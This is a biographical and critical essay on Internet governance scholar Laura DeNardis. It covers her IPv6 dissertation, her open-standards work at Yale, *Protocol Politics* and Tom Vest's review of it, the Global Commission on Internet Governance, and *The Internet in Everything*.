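# Laura DeNardis: a career from network engineering to digital ethics

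## Engineering, consulting and a doctorate on Internet addresses, 1988 to 2006

Laura DeNardis is an American scholar of Internet governance. She holds the endowed chair in Technology, Ethics, and Society at Georgetown University and directs its Center for Digital Ethics. Internet governance is the design and administration of the technologies that keep the Internet running, and the policy that people make through them. In *Laura DeNardis ’88*, a profile for Dartmouth College's alumni magazine, Furlong (2017) quotes her calling the term "Internet governance" an oxymoron. DeNardis told Furlong that it makes no sense to ask who should run the Internet, because there is no one system to run. Running it involves many separate tasks, such as managing domain names (the readable names of websites) and regulating content.

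Her first research concerned the numbering of devices on the Internet, a task few users notice. A protocol is a shared technical rule that lets devices exchange data. The Internet Protocol, or IP, sets out how to divide information into small packets and label each one with the numbers of its sender and destination. These numbers, called IP addresses, are unique, and each identifies a device's location on the Internet, much as a postal address identifies a house. Somebody therefore has to keep track of who holds which number, which gives them some power over everyone who wants to connect.

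### Two engineering degrees and a change of field

DeNardis graduated from Dartmouth in 1988 with a degree in engineering sciences and earned a Master of Engineering at Cornell in 1989. From 1989 to 1994, according to the Carnegie Council's page *Laura DeNardis*, she was a computer networking consultant at Ernst & Young, and in the 1990s she was president of Atlantic Consulting Group, an Internet strategy firm. Corporate networks of that period used a mix of protocols. Boeing, a case she later used in her dissertation, told the Internet's engineers in 1994 that it ran at least sixteen families of protocols and did not want another.

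DeNardis then moved into science and technology studies (STS), which examines how society shapes science and technology and is shaped by them. In the fall of 2002, as a doctoral student in STS at Virginia Tech, she wrote a research paper for Janet Abbate's course on the culture, politics and history of the Internet. Abbate's history, *Inventing the Internet* (1999), had described technical standards as "politics by other means". By March 2006 the paper had grown into a dissertation under Abbate's supervision. *IPv6: Politics of the Next Generation Internet* (DeNardis, 2006) describes how the Internet got a new addressing standard and what people wanted from it. She returned to the subject in her book *Protocol Politics* (2009).

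### The address arithmetic

The older standard, IPv4, dates from 1981 and gives every address 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1. That allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, fewer than one for each person alive. The intended successor, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible addresses, so IPv6 allows 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which is nearly 8 × 10^28 times as many as IPv4.

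IPv4's small supply of addresses was also allocated inefficiently. Each address had a part for the network and a part for the individual device, and until the mid-1990s institutions received addresses in blocks of three fixed sizes: 256, 65,536 or 16,777,216. An organization that wanted 30,000 had to take 65,536. Halliburton, a Texas company, received one of the largest blocks in March 1993. All the addresses in such a block share the first 8 of their 32 bits, so the company held 1/2^8, or 1/256, of the world's supply.

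Many of these addresses were unused. DeNardis drew on the engineers' own records, which showed that the Internet connected about 159,000 computers in 1989. Institutions, the great majority of them American, already held more than 600 million addresses, almost 4,000 for every connected computer. The shortage therefore came partly from the way engineers had grouped the addresses, and partly from their habit of giving them free to whoever asked first. DeNardis's engineering training shows in this analysis, which traces the scarcity to administrative decisions built into the address format instead of taking it as given.

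### Reading the engineers' mail

DeNardis searched the archives of the public mailing lists where the people who set Internet standards did much of their arguing. She read them beside the Requests for Comments, the numbered documents in which engineers have published proposals and standards since 1969. Those documents mostly give the agreed version, and the arguments behind it survive on the lists. Noel Chiappa, a veteran of the standards work, wrote in May 1994 that the whole search for a new protocol had been "utterly back to front". The method has a limit in a study of who had a say, because a mailing list records only the people who wrote to it.

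DeNardis drew her questions about this material from STS. Ken Alder, a historian of the metric system in revolutionary France, gave her the idea that a measure that looks neutral can reflect the interests of the people who created it. She took "institutional ethnography" from Arturo Escobar, a critic of development policy. The term means studying the institution that announces a problem rather than the people said to suffer from it. She applied these ideas to addresses by asking who first declared a shortage and what they gained from the proposed solution.

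She also adapted "presumptive anomaly," the historian Edward Constant's term for a technology that still works but that science predicts will fail under future conditions. IPv4 roughly fit this description in 1990, because billions of its addresses were still unassigned. In Constant's account, scientific knowledge drives the change. DeNardis pointed instead to rising demand and to the political and economic pressures on the engineers who predicted that addresses would run out.

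### How the engineers chose IPv6

In 1990 the Internet Activities Board made the final decisions on Internet standards. Its chairman appointed the members, eleven men, most of them American. Below the board, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose mailing lists anyone could join, did most of the drafting. That August, three participants at an IETF meeting projected that much of the address space would be used up by March 1994. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a rival family of protocols, which most Western European governments supported and the US government nominally supported.

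The two matters came together in June 1992, when the Board met in Kobe, Japan, and proposed replacing IP with CLNP, an ISO protocol that allowed much longer addresses. DeNardis quotes at length the furious reaction on the IETF lists. Some members objected that the Board had held no open hearing, and others feared that every later change to the Internet's central protocol would need ISO's approval. At the next IETF meeting, David Clark of MIT gave the Board's opponents a creed, rejecting "kings, presidents and voting" in favor of "rough consensus and running code". The Board withdrew its proposal.

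Three candidates reached the final round in 1994. Reviewers thought one, CATNIP, was too incomplete to judge. That left TUBA, which used ISO's CLNP, and SIPP, which longstanding IETF members had designed as an extension of the existing IP. In July Scott Bradner and Allison Mankin, the engineers in charge of the selection, recommended SIPP, with its addresses lengthened from 64 to 128 bits. The IETF's steering group approved the choice on November 17, and SIPP became IPv6.

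Bradner and Mankin had told the IETF to dismiss the pressure for convergence with ISO as "not a technical requirement". DeNardis objects that this treated the wish to join ISO as political but the wish to avoid it as technical. She also found that the final recommendation omitted only one of the technical criteria that two other engineers had drawn up. The missing criterion, headed "One Protocol to Bind Them All", called for IP connectivity across the whole Internet. By her reading, neither of SIPP's rivals could have met it, so including it would have made the leaning towards SIPP obvious.

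This is good evidence that control mattered, but not that it alone decided the choice. A 1993 comparison had found the leading proposals too similar to separate on technical merit, and the reviewers in 1994 agreed that both SIPP and TUBA would work. But in the scorecard that DeNardis reprints, SIPP fully met ten of the nineteen published criteria and TUBA only six, although SIPP failed on the transition from IPv4, where TUBA got a mixed mark. An engineer with no stake in the dispute could have preferred SIPP on those marks. The evidence supports her more careful wording, that the selection was "not exclusively technical".

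### What governments and campaigners wanted from it

IPv6 handles addressing and routing, and most users would never notice a switch to it, but governments expected it to bring large economic benefits. In 2000 Japan's prime minister, Yoshiro Mori, set a 2005 deadline for moving every business and public-sector computer to IPv6, as part of a plan to recover from a decade of stagnation. The council that advised him was led by the chairman of Sony, which planned to give an IPv6 address to every television and game console. South Korea's government forecast that IPv6 would create 53,000 jobs. One advocacy group in Sacramento suggested that an IPv6 Internet might eventually locate the first cancer cell in a person's body.

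American organizations had plenty of addresses and mostly ignored the new standard, but in June 2003 the Department of Defense ordered a transition to it by 2008. In its memorandum, the department cited a need for more addresses. Days later its chief information officer, John Stenbit, told reporters that security and quality of service were important to the department and the address shortage was not.

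DeNardis tested some of these promises against the technology. Advocates called IPv6 more secure because the standard requires support for IPsec, an encryption protocol. She pointed out that nobody has to switch IPsec on, and that it also works with IPv4. Federal auditors had warned in 2005 that dormant IPv6 features in ordinary products could let traffic bypass security systems. She also criticized a popular statistic, that Stanford University held more addresses than China. This had once been true, but Stanford gave back its largest block around 2000 and China kept receiving more. The European Commission was still using the comparison in 2002. When Japan's deadline arrived, the national transition had not happened.

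### Who hands out the numbers

For years one man, Jon Postel of the University of Southern California, decided who received blocks of addresses. His colleagues trusted him, the Defense Department backed him, and the work was hardly controversial. In the 1990s regional registries took over much of the distribution. After 1998 central control passed to ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a private nonprofit in California overseen by the US Commerce Department.

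In 2005 a United Nations working group proposed to end that oversight. It also defined Internet governance as the development and application, by governments, the private sector and civil society, of shared principles, rules and procedures that shape the Internet's evolution and use. DeNardis thought this so broad that a reader might dismiss it as no definition at all, but she found implicit positions in it. It gave governments a role, assumed shared norms among states as far apart on censorship as China and France, and did not name the technical community, which had done much of the governing until then. The dispute ended that November at a UN summit in Tunis, where governments left ICANN's position unchanged and created an Internet Governance Forum with no formal authority.

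The working group had based its case largely on the needs of developing countries. DeNardis doubted this argument, since IPv6 had made addresses plentiful, and she saw the impasse as a fight over political control rather than scarcity. Her own figures for 2005 give some support to both sides. Asia-Pacific, Europe and North America each had roughly a third of the IPv4 allocations, a much more even split than before, but Africa and Latin America had only 4 percent between them. The plentiful addresses in IPv6 were a weak answer to that disparity because hardly anyone used the new standard yet.

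### Protocols as politics

The concluding chapter draws a general argument about standards from these histories. Devices that do not follow a protocol cannot take part, so choosing one protocol excludes the others. People with the power, access and knowledge to influence the choice make it, and the result reflects their interests. Choosing SIPP, for example, kept authority over the Internet's design with the IETF. Other people then use the finished standard for their own purposes. Mori wanted the same specification for economic recovery, the Pentagon for war and campaigners for world peace. A standard can also create a finite resource, as IPv4 did with addresses, and people compete to control that resource once they see its value.

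DeNardis links much of the conflict to a loss of trust. The Internet's first users were also its developers, and many of them knew one another, but later they had to deal with a public they didn't know. When the IETF discussed whether the market should pick the new protocol, one participant endorsed the view that "we still need Computer Science Ph.D.s to run our networks". Companies put firewalls inside the network, which went against the engineers' principle that the machines at its edges should handle such functions.

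DeNardis argued that Internet standards-setting was less participatory and democratic than scholars such as Lawrence Lessig had claimed. She granted that anyone could join an IETF working group and read its records. But useful participation took rare expertise and often an employer willing to pay for it, and the public call for requirements went out in December 1993, when the competing proposals already existed. She also thought the IETF contradicted itself by presenting its decisions as purely technical and its process as democratic, because a process cannot be both apolitical and a democratic political structure.

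A defender of the IETF could reply that it is fair to expect expertise from people designing a protocol, and that in 1992 an open body did overrule a closed one. DeNardis's phrase, "a somewhat closed process", is compatible with both points. But she rejected the popular idea that nobody controls the Internet. At Stenbit's press briefing in 2003, a questioner asked which body had defined the standard that the US military was about to adopt. Stenbit answered that some organization did, but he was not certain which.

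## Yale Law School and the first books, 2006 to 2011

After her doctorate, DeNardis joined the Information Society Project at Yale Law School in 2006 as a postdoctoral fellow. The project is a research program under Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law, whose fellows study how law and new technology affect each other. The call for applicants that DeNardis signed for 2009–2010 lists fields from free speech and privacy to biotechnology, including "standards and technology policy". She was executive director by June 2008, since she signed with that title a call for fellows in innovation and intellectual property reform that closed that month. According to the Carnegie Council, she held the post until 2011. She also taught at the law school as a lecturer.

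DeNardis wrote her first book, *Information Technology in Theory* (2007), with Pelin Aksoy. *Reconfiguring Friendships*, a Berkman Center notice for an October 2007 event at Harvard, introduced her as the book's co-author. She spoke there about open standards, her main subject in her first years at Yale.

### What makes a standard open

Products from different makers can work together, or interoperate, only if they follow the same standard. An open standard is a technical specification that anyone can read and use, ideally developed in a process that anyone can join. A lot of money depended on the details of standards, because a company with a patent on part of one might be able to charge everyone who built products with it.

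On February 3, 2007, the Yale project held a symposium on open standards, with panels on technology, economics, politics and law. Katz (2007), in *Yale ISP's Open Standards International Symposium*, billed it as the first academic conference to treat open standards in that wider context. The speakers included DeNardis, officials from China, Belgium and South Africa, and standards executives from IBM and Sun Microsystems.

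That November she and Eric Tam published a white paper, *Open Documents and Democracy* (DeNardis and Tam 2007). Economists had defended open standards as good for competition, but DeNardis and Tam wanted a defense based on democratic principles. They began by defining a completely open standard as one that anyone can help develop without paying a fee, with public drafts, minutes and objections. The finished text is free to read, and its owners promise irrevocably not to charge royalties. Users can then choose among competing products and don't lose their old files when a new version appears. Unlike some earlier definitions, theirs does not require consensus, because a minority that likes the status quo could use such a rule to block change.

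DeNardis and Tam meant this definition as one end of a scale. At the other end is a specification that a single company writes, owns and keeps secret. They did not want every standard to meet the definition, because open procedures take time and money and sometimes make little difference.

Their definitions of a standard are not quite consistent. They defined a standard broadly as any specification meant to provide a common design, and accepted that one company's market dominance can create one. Later in the paper, they held that a wholly closed specification is not a standard. DeNardis kept this narrower definition in GISWatch's *Opening standards, opening human liberty*, a report on standards and access to knowledge. Under that definition, the unpublished file formats that most offices relied on in 2007 were not standards.

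### When democracy needs openness

DeNardis and Tam argued that the need for openness depends on what a standard affects. They set the strictest requirements for elections, where they said citizens must be able to inspect the specifications of electronic voting systems. Even a fee for reading the specifications would make some people less able than others to check a result. Royalties might be acceptable, as long as they did not leave districts with different voting technology.

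The authors next considered access to government information. Citizens need this information all the time, not only on election days, so the authors ruled out royalties and incompatible formats that would make access cost more for some people than for others. They thought the danger was less urgent than in voting, where a manipulated standard could corrupt a single decisive event.

Other standards matter because government services depend on them. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, victims could at first register online for federal aid only with Microsoft's Internet Explorer. DeNardis and Tam wanted the public to have a say in how standards for disaster response and national security were developed, so that private interests could not override public ones.

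Their main example was documents. A written record preserves what a government decided and the reasons it gave, so critics can hold officials to it years later. An electronic record is readable only with software that can interpret its format. If one company keeps that format secret and later drops the product, the public may lose access to the record.

The paper's longest example is Massachusetts. In 2005 the state put the OpenDocument Format (ODF), a published set of rules for text files, spreadsheets and presentations, on its list of required standards, although most of its offices used Microsoft Office. Eric Kriss, the state's secretary of administration and finance, argued that public records must stay "independent and free forever". Microsoft objected strongly, and other critics cited the cost of switching, the needs of disabled employees and the way the state had reached its decision.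 Kriss and two successive chief information officers resigned amid the controversy. In August 2007 the state revised the list to accept Microsoft's new format, Office Open XML, alongside ODF.

Microsoft's format was by then free to download, so it was open by a simple definition. DeNardis and Tam reported complaints that one company still controlled it, and that parts of it were undocumented and not covered by Microsoft's promise not to sue over patents. Their fuller definition helps here because it distinguishes publishing a specification from giving up control of it.

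The other governments had an easier time. The National Archives of Australia accepted files in any format, converted them to ODF and kept the originals. Belgium required its federal departments to be able to read ODF by September 2007 but let them keep their existing software if they added a translator. Brazil recommended ODF and classed Microsoft's older Word format as "in transition", which meant it would be replaced unless it came to meet the policy.

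DeNardis and Tam concluded that the move to open standards was highly beneficial for citizens who care about democratic values. Their cases only weakly support such a broad conclusion. All four governments had chosen ODF, and DeNardis and Tam recorded the governments' stated reasons, not whether citizens later found records easier to get. They also listed the concern about disabled employees without weighing it, although it is also a question of equal access. Their argument about archives is stronger, because the Australian agencies already had electronic records that nobody could read.

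DeNardis returned to these disputes as editor of *Opening Standards* (2011). The book's library record lists fourteen chapters, seven of them by people who had been on the program of the 2007 symposium. John Morris wrote on getting the public interest into standards-setting, Andrew Rens on document standards in South Africa and Pamela Samuelson on whether anyone should hold copyright in a standard. Andrew Russell examined how the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, arrived at its patent policy.

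The volume appeared in a series on the information society that DeNardis had co-founded at MIT Press. In *Information Society Series Book*, her co-editor on the series, Zimmer (2011), described "heated battles" over the definition of openness and wrote that the book recommends a framework for defining it.

### From dissertation to *Protocol Politics*

*Protocol Politics* (2009) retold the dissertation's history of IPv6 for general readers and added a chapter mainly about privacy, "Architecting Civil Liberties". Penguin Random House describes the book's key insight as "protocols are political".

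Privacy is a good test of that idea because a technical convenience in IPv6 turned out to affect it. The standard let a device build the second half of its address from the permanent number of its network hardware. When someone carried a laptop from home to an office, only the first half of the address changed, so an observer could recognize the machine in both places. *IPv6 addresses privacy review*, a later review by the Internet Architecture Board (formerly the Internet Activities Board), reports that major compliance tests kept requiring support for such addresses after engineers had identified the risk, and that products without that support could lose eligibility for government contracts.

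The book's final chapter also differed from the dissertation's, making recommendations where the dissertation had raised doubts about how democratic Internet standards-setting was. The publisher's contents list, which eCampus reproduces, includes a section called "Best Practices in Internet Standards Governance". DeNardis and Eddan Katz, then the Yale project's executive director, had submitted a paper with that title to the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2006. As the HKS Student Review summarizes it, the book's account of how protocols affect the public also covers many of the same topics as the white paper, including privacy and the technology of elections.

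### Tom Vest's review

The most detailed response to *Protocol Politics* came from Tom Vest, a consultant, who reviewed it in Cisco's *Internet Protocol Journal*, a publication for engineers. He called it "an important book" and its account of the IPv6 debate "a major feat of historical scholarship", and he told technologists not to dismiss its focus on power. But he thought this focus led DeNardis to "overreach a bit" and draw some prominent conclusions that the evidence did not support well.

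Vest's first objection was that DeNardis's book about scarcity left out another scarce resource, space in routing tables. Routers, the machines that forward packets, keep tables of the networks they can reach, and each block of addresses that a network announces separately adds an entry. Giving an organization one oversized block wasted addresses but kept those tables short. CircleID's *How did IPv6 come about anyway* says the engineers wanted a protocol that could grow efficiently in both addressing and routing. The omission is serious because the engineering benefit of some of that waste bears on DeNardis's explanation of why so many addresses went to so few institutions.

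Vest also complained that her opening and closing chapters treated technical expertise only as a source of authority, as if its content did not matter. Lawrence Lessig had popularized the idea that "code is law", meaning that software constrains people much as laws do. Vest answered that code has to run before it can be law, and that not every wish can become running code. His criticism may be fair to those two chapters, but it does not fit all her work. In her dissertation she had checked the claims for IPv6's security against how the technology worked, and the book kept a section on that question.

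Vest disputed the book's account of Europe, quoting a passage in which DeNardis wrote that there was, if anything, "market pressure" to choose a protocol from the ISO family, which had the backing of most Western European governments, influential technology companies and many users. Vest replied that European network operators had begun organizing in 1989 to exchange traffic using the Internet's own protocols. Their group became RIPE NCC, the first regional address registry and the model for those that followed in Asia, the Americas and Africa. Vest concluded that Europe had not been united behind ISO.

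DeNardis was right about the governments. Most of them, and the European Commission, would not fund Internet research, according to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015). In *A paper*, a 2021 thread on the Internet-history mailing list, Brian Carpenter, who was in the networking group at the physics laboratory CERN from 1985, recalled "tremendous pressure" from Commission officials and the established telephone carriers in favor of ISO's protocols. But he wrote in the same message that CERN had switched to the Internet's protocols because its suppliers supported them much more widely. That switch and the operators' movement that Vest described both count against "market pressure". The pressure for ISO in Europe seems to have come more from governments and carriers than from the market.

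Vest's last major objection concerned "free markets". He counted a dozen passages in which DeNardis contrasted them with the engineers' institutions, and complained that she never showed where a free market in protocols or addresses had existed. His inference that she preferred markets is doubtful. Many of the passages only report that nobody had traded addresses or chosen IPv6 in a market, and one warns that trading addresses might have unintended consequences. In her dissertation, DeNardis had given the absence of markets as a reason for using the methods of STS instead of classical economics. But Vest also cited a passage in which she blamed the slow adoption of IPv6 partly on the lack of a free market for protocols, and that causal claim does need some account of how such a market would work.

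Vest's broadest argument was that if every institution is political, calling the IETF political is no criticism, and a critic has to say which arrangement would be better and for whom. He thought "the IETF way" still stood up well. DeNardis had made proposals in her section on best practices, which Vest did not discuss. Those proposals bring their views closer together than the review suggests. In her GISWatch report, which refers readers to the book for the full framework, DeNardis names the IETF among the most open standards bodies and credits such bodies with the most innovative standards. She does not appear to have published a reply to the review.

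### A controversial thesis?

In *Celebrating 10 years of Protocol Politics* (2019), the Internet Governance Lab, which DeNardis directed at American University, claimed that the book's thesis had been controversial in 2009 but had since become central to discussions of Internet governance. As evidence, the lab cited a research group on human rights and protocols, chartered in 2017, in which people from the IETF took part.

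The lab had an obvious interest in saying so, and the idea was less new than this implies. Janet Abbate had called standards politics in 1999, and Vest thought DeNardis's approach "quite common" in the academic study of institutions. A draft that ten Oever edited for the human rights group traced engineers' awareness of political questions back to the early Internet community. The group's work shows that some engineers took the subject seriously, but others still rejected the idea. In the 2021 mailing-list thread, Andrew Malis, who had managed the ARPANET's move to the Internet's protocols, insisted that none of the decisions of the time had been political.

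Academics had different doubts. In *The Would-Be Technocracy*, Badiei and Fidler (2021) criticized the hope of protecting human rights by designing values into protocols. Their article cites DeNardis's book but examines the approach in general. They argued that protocols alone do not determine the state of human rights, and that researchers can measure a protocol's effect only in context. Another participant in the mailing-list thread took their point to be that no particular protocol has built-in politics, but still saw a political choice in the engineers' preference for sharing documents widely over waiting for official agreement.

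This criticism is a problem for the slogan that protocols are political, and for any attempt to infer a protocol's politics from its specification alone. It is less of a problem for DeNardis's history of IPv6, because most of its evidence concerns the people who chose the standard and the governments that later wanted different things from it.

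## American University and the Global Commission on Internet Governance, 2011 to 2022

DeNardis left Yale in 2011 for American University in Washington, D.C. According to Furlong, she became a professor and associate dean in its School of Communication in 2013. She co-founded the university's Internet Governance Lab, according to the lab's *Distinguished Senior Fellows* page, and was one of its faculty directors. CircleID's *IGF-USA Teaser* (2020) shows that she was also the school's interim dean by July 2020. According to a biography from Michigan State University's Quello Center, she held that post for two years, and in 2018 American University named her Scholar-Teacher of the Year, its highest faculty honor.

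In her work on IPv6, DeNardis had mostly studied the people who design the Internet's infrastructure. At American University she turned to studying people who use that infrastructure for purposes other than keeping the Internet running.

### Control through infrastructure

In a 2012 article, "Hidden Levers of Internet Control", DeNardis argued that governments and media companies had turned to the technical systems people need to reach material online, because the material itself was hard to control. A government can't easily censor a newspaper published abroad, and a film studio can't easily stop piracy when anyone can make a new copy in seconds. Francesca Musiani, who later edited two books with DeNardis, described the result as governance "using the Internet's infrastructure" rather than governance of it.

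The article covered "kill switches", which cut off whole networks, and the companies that stopped serving WikiLeaks after it released American diplomatic cables. It also covered the domain name system (DNS), which *Five Destabilizing Trends in Internet Governance* (2015), by DeNardis, called perhaps the clearest example of the trend. The DNS is the directory that translates a name such as wikipedia.org into an IP address. Each ending, such as .com, has a registry, an organization that keeps the authoritative record of the names under it.

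Suppose a site sells counterfeit handbags from a server abroad. American investigators can block it without finding the seller by having the registry delete the site's record, so that lookups fail, or point its name to another server, which shows visitors a law enforcement notice. The site's files stay in place, but people who type its name no longer reach them. Because an American company runs the .com registry, a US order can have this effect worldwide. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has long used such seizures, and "Hidden Levers" cites a list of 82 that the agency announced in November 2010.

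A seizure takes down a whole site, including any lawful material on it. DeNardis also worried about the directory, which is reliable only if a name leads to the same place for everyone. Some governments order Internet providers within their borders to ignore the registry's record and give users a false answer or none. This interferes with DNSSEC, a protocol that lets a computer check cryptographically that an answer is genuine. DNSSEC cannot distinguish a censor's false answer from one a criminal uses to send people to a fake bank site.

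The theory explains why governments and companies use these tools, but it does not show that the tools work. DeNardis herself compared blocking pirate sites to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Other scholars have continued to study the trend. In *Infrastructural power*, Ortiz Freuler (2025) grouped states' current interventions in the Internet's physical and technical architecture into six strategies.

In *Governance by Infrastructure*, DeNardis and Musiani (2014) stressed that the trend toward governing through internet infrastructure leaves private companies to carry out surveillance, censorship and law enforcement for others. The essay introduced *The Turn to Infrastructure in Internet Governance* (2016), which they edited with Derrick Cogburn and Nanette Levinson. The four also edited *Researching Internet Governance* (2020), which covers the field's methods and frameworks.

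### *The Global War for Internet Governance*

DeNardis's 2014 book, *The Global War for Internet Governance*, covered the whole field, which she divided into six functions. The examples below come mainly from her 2015 essay and from a talk on the book that Joanne Myers hosted at the Carnegie Council in February 2014.

| Function | Who mainly does it | A dispute it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Managing names and numbers | ICANN, registries and sellers of domain names | Whether the company Amazon or the countries of the Amazon rainforest should control .amazon |
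| Setting technical standards | Engineers at bodies such as the IETF, most of them employed by companies | How strong encryption should be |
| Connecting networks | Network operators, through private contracts | Whether content companies should have to pay to reach users in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Companies, governments and emergency response teams | How far to weaken security for the sake of law enforcement |
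| Making policy on platforms | Search engines and social media companies | Which posts to remove and what personal data to collect |
| Enforcing intellectual property through infrastructure | Internet providers, registries and platforms | Whether to cut off households for repeated copyright infringement |

Her interest in cybersecurity began in 1988, when she was a graduate student at Cornell. Another student in her building released the Morris worm, a program that took down roughly a tenth of the Internet.

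Companies do most of this work, and governments delegate more of it to them. A state may ask a search engine to remove links or a social network to hand over a user's data, and a global company gets such requests from many governments with conflicting laws. At the Carnegie Council, an audience member asked who holds these companies accountable. DeNardis had no general answer and said that the question varied from area to area. In standards-setting, she thought legitimacy came partly from expertise and partly from open participation and published results. Standards-setting is one of the easier cases, since platforms do not write their rules on speech through an open process like the IETF's.

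In the same talk, DeNardis called herself an advocate of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, governments, engineers and civil society share rule-making. But she did not want people to treat it as a value in itself, and she thought it wrong for some tasks. If someone stole her identity, for instance, she would want the government to step in. She said arguments about multistakeholder governance were sometimes only about who could attend a conference, while the actual governing happened elsewhere.

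Eduardo Ulibarri, Costa Rica's ambassador to the United Nations, told DeNardis that his country preferred the current system to one run by governments, but that this "doesn't mean that we feel good at all". His main concerns included privacy and the gap between people with and without Internet access. DeNardis replied that a balance of powers was the best way to keep the Internet stable, and that the hard part was working out the right balance for each task.

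### CIGI and the Global Commission

During the Obama administration, DeNardis sat on the State Department's Advisory Committee on International Communications and Information Policy. She was also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada. CIGI's *Fragmentation, Censorship and Political Surveillance of the Internet Are Among Risks* (August 2013), a press release for one of her papers, lists her as a senior fellow, and so does her 2015 essay. Sources disagree on when the fellowship ended.

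In January 2014 the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Chatham House, a policy institute in London, launched the Global Commission on Internet Governance. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired the commission. Its 29 members included Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that the commission had no official standing despite its name.

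DeNardis was director of research until the commission reported in 2016. A network of academics and practitioners wrote more than 50 papers for it, on subjects such as human rights, trade and the risk that the Internet would split into separate national networks. One paper, by James Kaplan and Kayvaun Rowshankish, was about laws that require banks to keep data within a country, and drew on a McKinsey survey in which financial executives complained of complexity and lost efficiency. CIGI and the polling firm Ipsos also surveyed more than 23,000 Internet users in 24 countries.

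In *One Internet* (2016), the Global Commission on Internet Governance called for a "social compact" among governments, companies, engineers and citizens. It wanted governments to stop demanding back doors, which are deliberate weaknesses that let the authorities read encrypted data. Surveillance, it said, should be necessary, proportionate and limited to legally authorized purposes that officials have stated in advance, and states should agree on a list of infrastructure they will not attack. The commission also asked manufacturers to accept legal liability for the quality of their technology, and organizations that lose personal data to compensate the people affected. To bring more people online, it recommended competition among Internet providers, with public investment where the market fell short.

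The Register's *Top boffins detail how to save the open internet from breaking itself* (2016) praised the report as a summary but found little in it that was new. It also complained that the commission had not explained why China and Russia wanted a different system. The report gave one paragraph to the case for a strong government role and three pages to the existing approach. This was a weakness in a plan that depended on very wide agreement, and according to EFF the commission itself acknowledged that a universal compact might be impossible. EFF supported many of the recommendations, but noted that the commission wanted multistakeholder processes to settle disputes such as the one over encryption, and that such processes barely existed outside the narrow area of names and numbers.

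### Cyber sovereignty

Five months later, DeNardis gave a fuller account of the view the commission had neglected. *The Rising Geopolitics of Internet Governance*, a paper for Columbia University (DeNardis, Goldstein and Gross, 2016), contrasted two models. One is the existing distributed system, in which governments, companies, engineers and new institutions such as ICANN each do part of the work. The other is cyber sovereignty, the view that each state should control the Internet within its borders. Its supporters also want governments to make the shared decisions, preferably through the United Nations, as the presidents of China and Russia had proposed that June.

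The paper came after the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN's work on names and numbers on October 1, 2016, a victory for the distributed system. Foreign governments had objected to this oversight for more than a decade, and more loudly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. DeNardis and her co-authors expected the conflict to shift to technical standards, data storage and connected devices.

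Their main objection to cyber sovereignty was that national borders do not fit the way networks operate. A company may store copies of its data in several countries to be closer to users and to have a backup if one site fails. Data localization laws, such as the one that took effect in Russia in 2015, require companies to keep citizens' data inside the country. A large company can afford to rebuild its network, but a new one may not be able to put servers in every market. They also argued that gathering a nation's data in one place could make it easier to spy on. These are good arguments about cost and security, but users surveyed for the Global Commission somewhat favored data localization.

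The authors' historical claim is weaker. They thought the Internet very likely would not have grown so fast if governments had imposed such controls decades ago. Yet they reported that China, their prime example of cyber sovereignty, had more Internet users than the United States had people, and had produced companies such as Alibaba. China may have benefited from technology that engineers developed under freer conditions elsewhere, but its growth shows that the Internet can expand rapidly under heavy state control.

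They also gave the example of Pakistan's 2008 attempt to block YouTube, which made the site unreachable far beyond Pakistan, but wrongly described it as a DNS change that spread. The fault was in routing. Pakistan Telecom announced a false route to YouTube's addresses, and other networks accepted it. The incident still supports their broader point that a national block can do global damage.

Besides blaming authoritarian states, the paper counted American pressure for back doors among the threats to the Internet's security. It also said that companies that build closed systems to shut out competitors would cause many of the same problems. Its contrast between the two models is therefore less clear, because a private company can also fragment the network.

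### *The Internet in Everything*

The Columbia paper mentioned attackers who had taken over insecure baby monitors and surveillance cameras and used them to disrupt other systems, including the DNS. DeNardis made such devices, which she called cyber-physical systems, the subject of *The Internet in Everything* (2020). These are networked devices that sense or act on the physical world, such as connected cars and pacemakers. She argued that their spread had turned the Internet from a communication network into a control network. An outage had once cut people off from messages and information, but now it could stop them from driving or getting medical care. A security failure therefore threatened their safety as well as their speech and privacy.

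In her account of privacy, constant data collection is part of the service these devices provide, because a sensor takes a measurement, the system acts on it and the sensor measures again. Websites ask users to accept a privacy policy, but many devices have no screen to show one, and a passing driver cannot consent to a license-plate reader. DeNardis proposed that companies collect only what they need for innovation and efficient operation. She did not want to stop data collection entirely, because it has benefits. Farm sensors, for example, can reduce the use of water and pesticides.

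DeNardis blamed poor security partly on the market. The buyer of a cheap camera may never notice that attackers are using it against someone else, so neither buyer nor maker has much reason to pay for better protection. She therefore thought voluntary self-regulation was inadequate and called for clearer rules on who is liable when a device fails. She also warned about governments that find software flaws and keep them secret for use in attacks, since the same flaws leave everyone else exposed.

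In the book, DeNardis revised some of her earlier positions. In her 2015 essay, she had judged new trends against principles that the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the IETF, called "invariants". One was that any point on the network should be able to reach any other. In 2020 she wrote that such principles were not fixed and should not be, and that sensors in the American energy grid should not be easily accessible from Russia. Falencik (2021), in *Laura DeNardis, The Internet in Everything*, understood her to mean that some fragmentation among devices can limit the damage from weak security. DeNardis also put private-sector leadership of Internet governance, which she had defended in 2016, "on the table for debate".

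Richard Hill highly recommended the book in *In Everything, Freedom for Whom?* but thought its evidence called for more government involvement than DeNardis accepted. Hill is a former senior official at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that supporters of a larger government role often favor. DeNardis had asked what makes private governance legitimate, and his answer was "nothing, look at the mess". He also found the book US-centered, complaining that it treated Russian interference in American elections as fact but called certain American actions "alleged".

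Hill made a good point about privacy. DeNardis wrote that market incentives often discourage it, yet she called for multistakeholder solutions, which would give a say to the companies that profit from the data. Her position is consistent only if governments can overrule those companies. Hill was less convincing on the certificates that prove a website's identity. DeNardis had written that someone must vouch for whoever vouches for the site, and so on. Hill replied that in the original design a national government would have run or licensed the final authority. But a government with that power could vouch for counterfeit sites, the kind of control through infrastructure DeNardis had been warning about since 2012.

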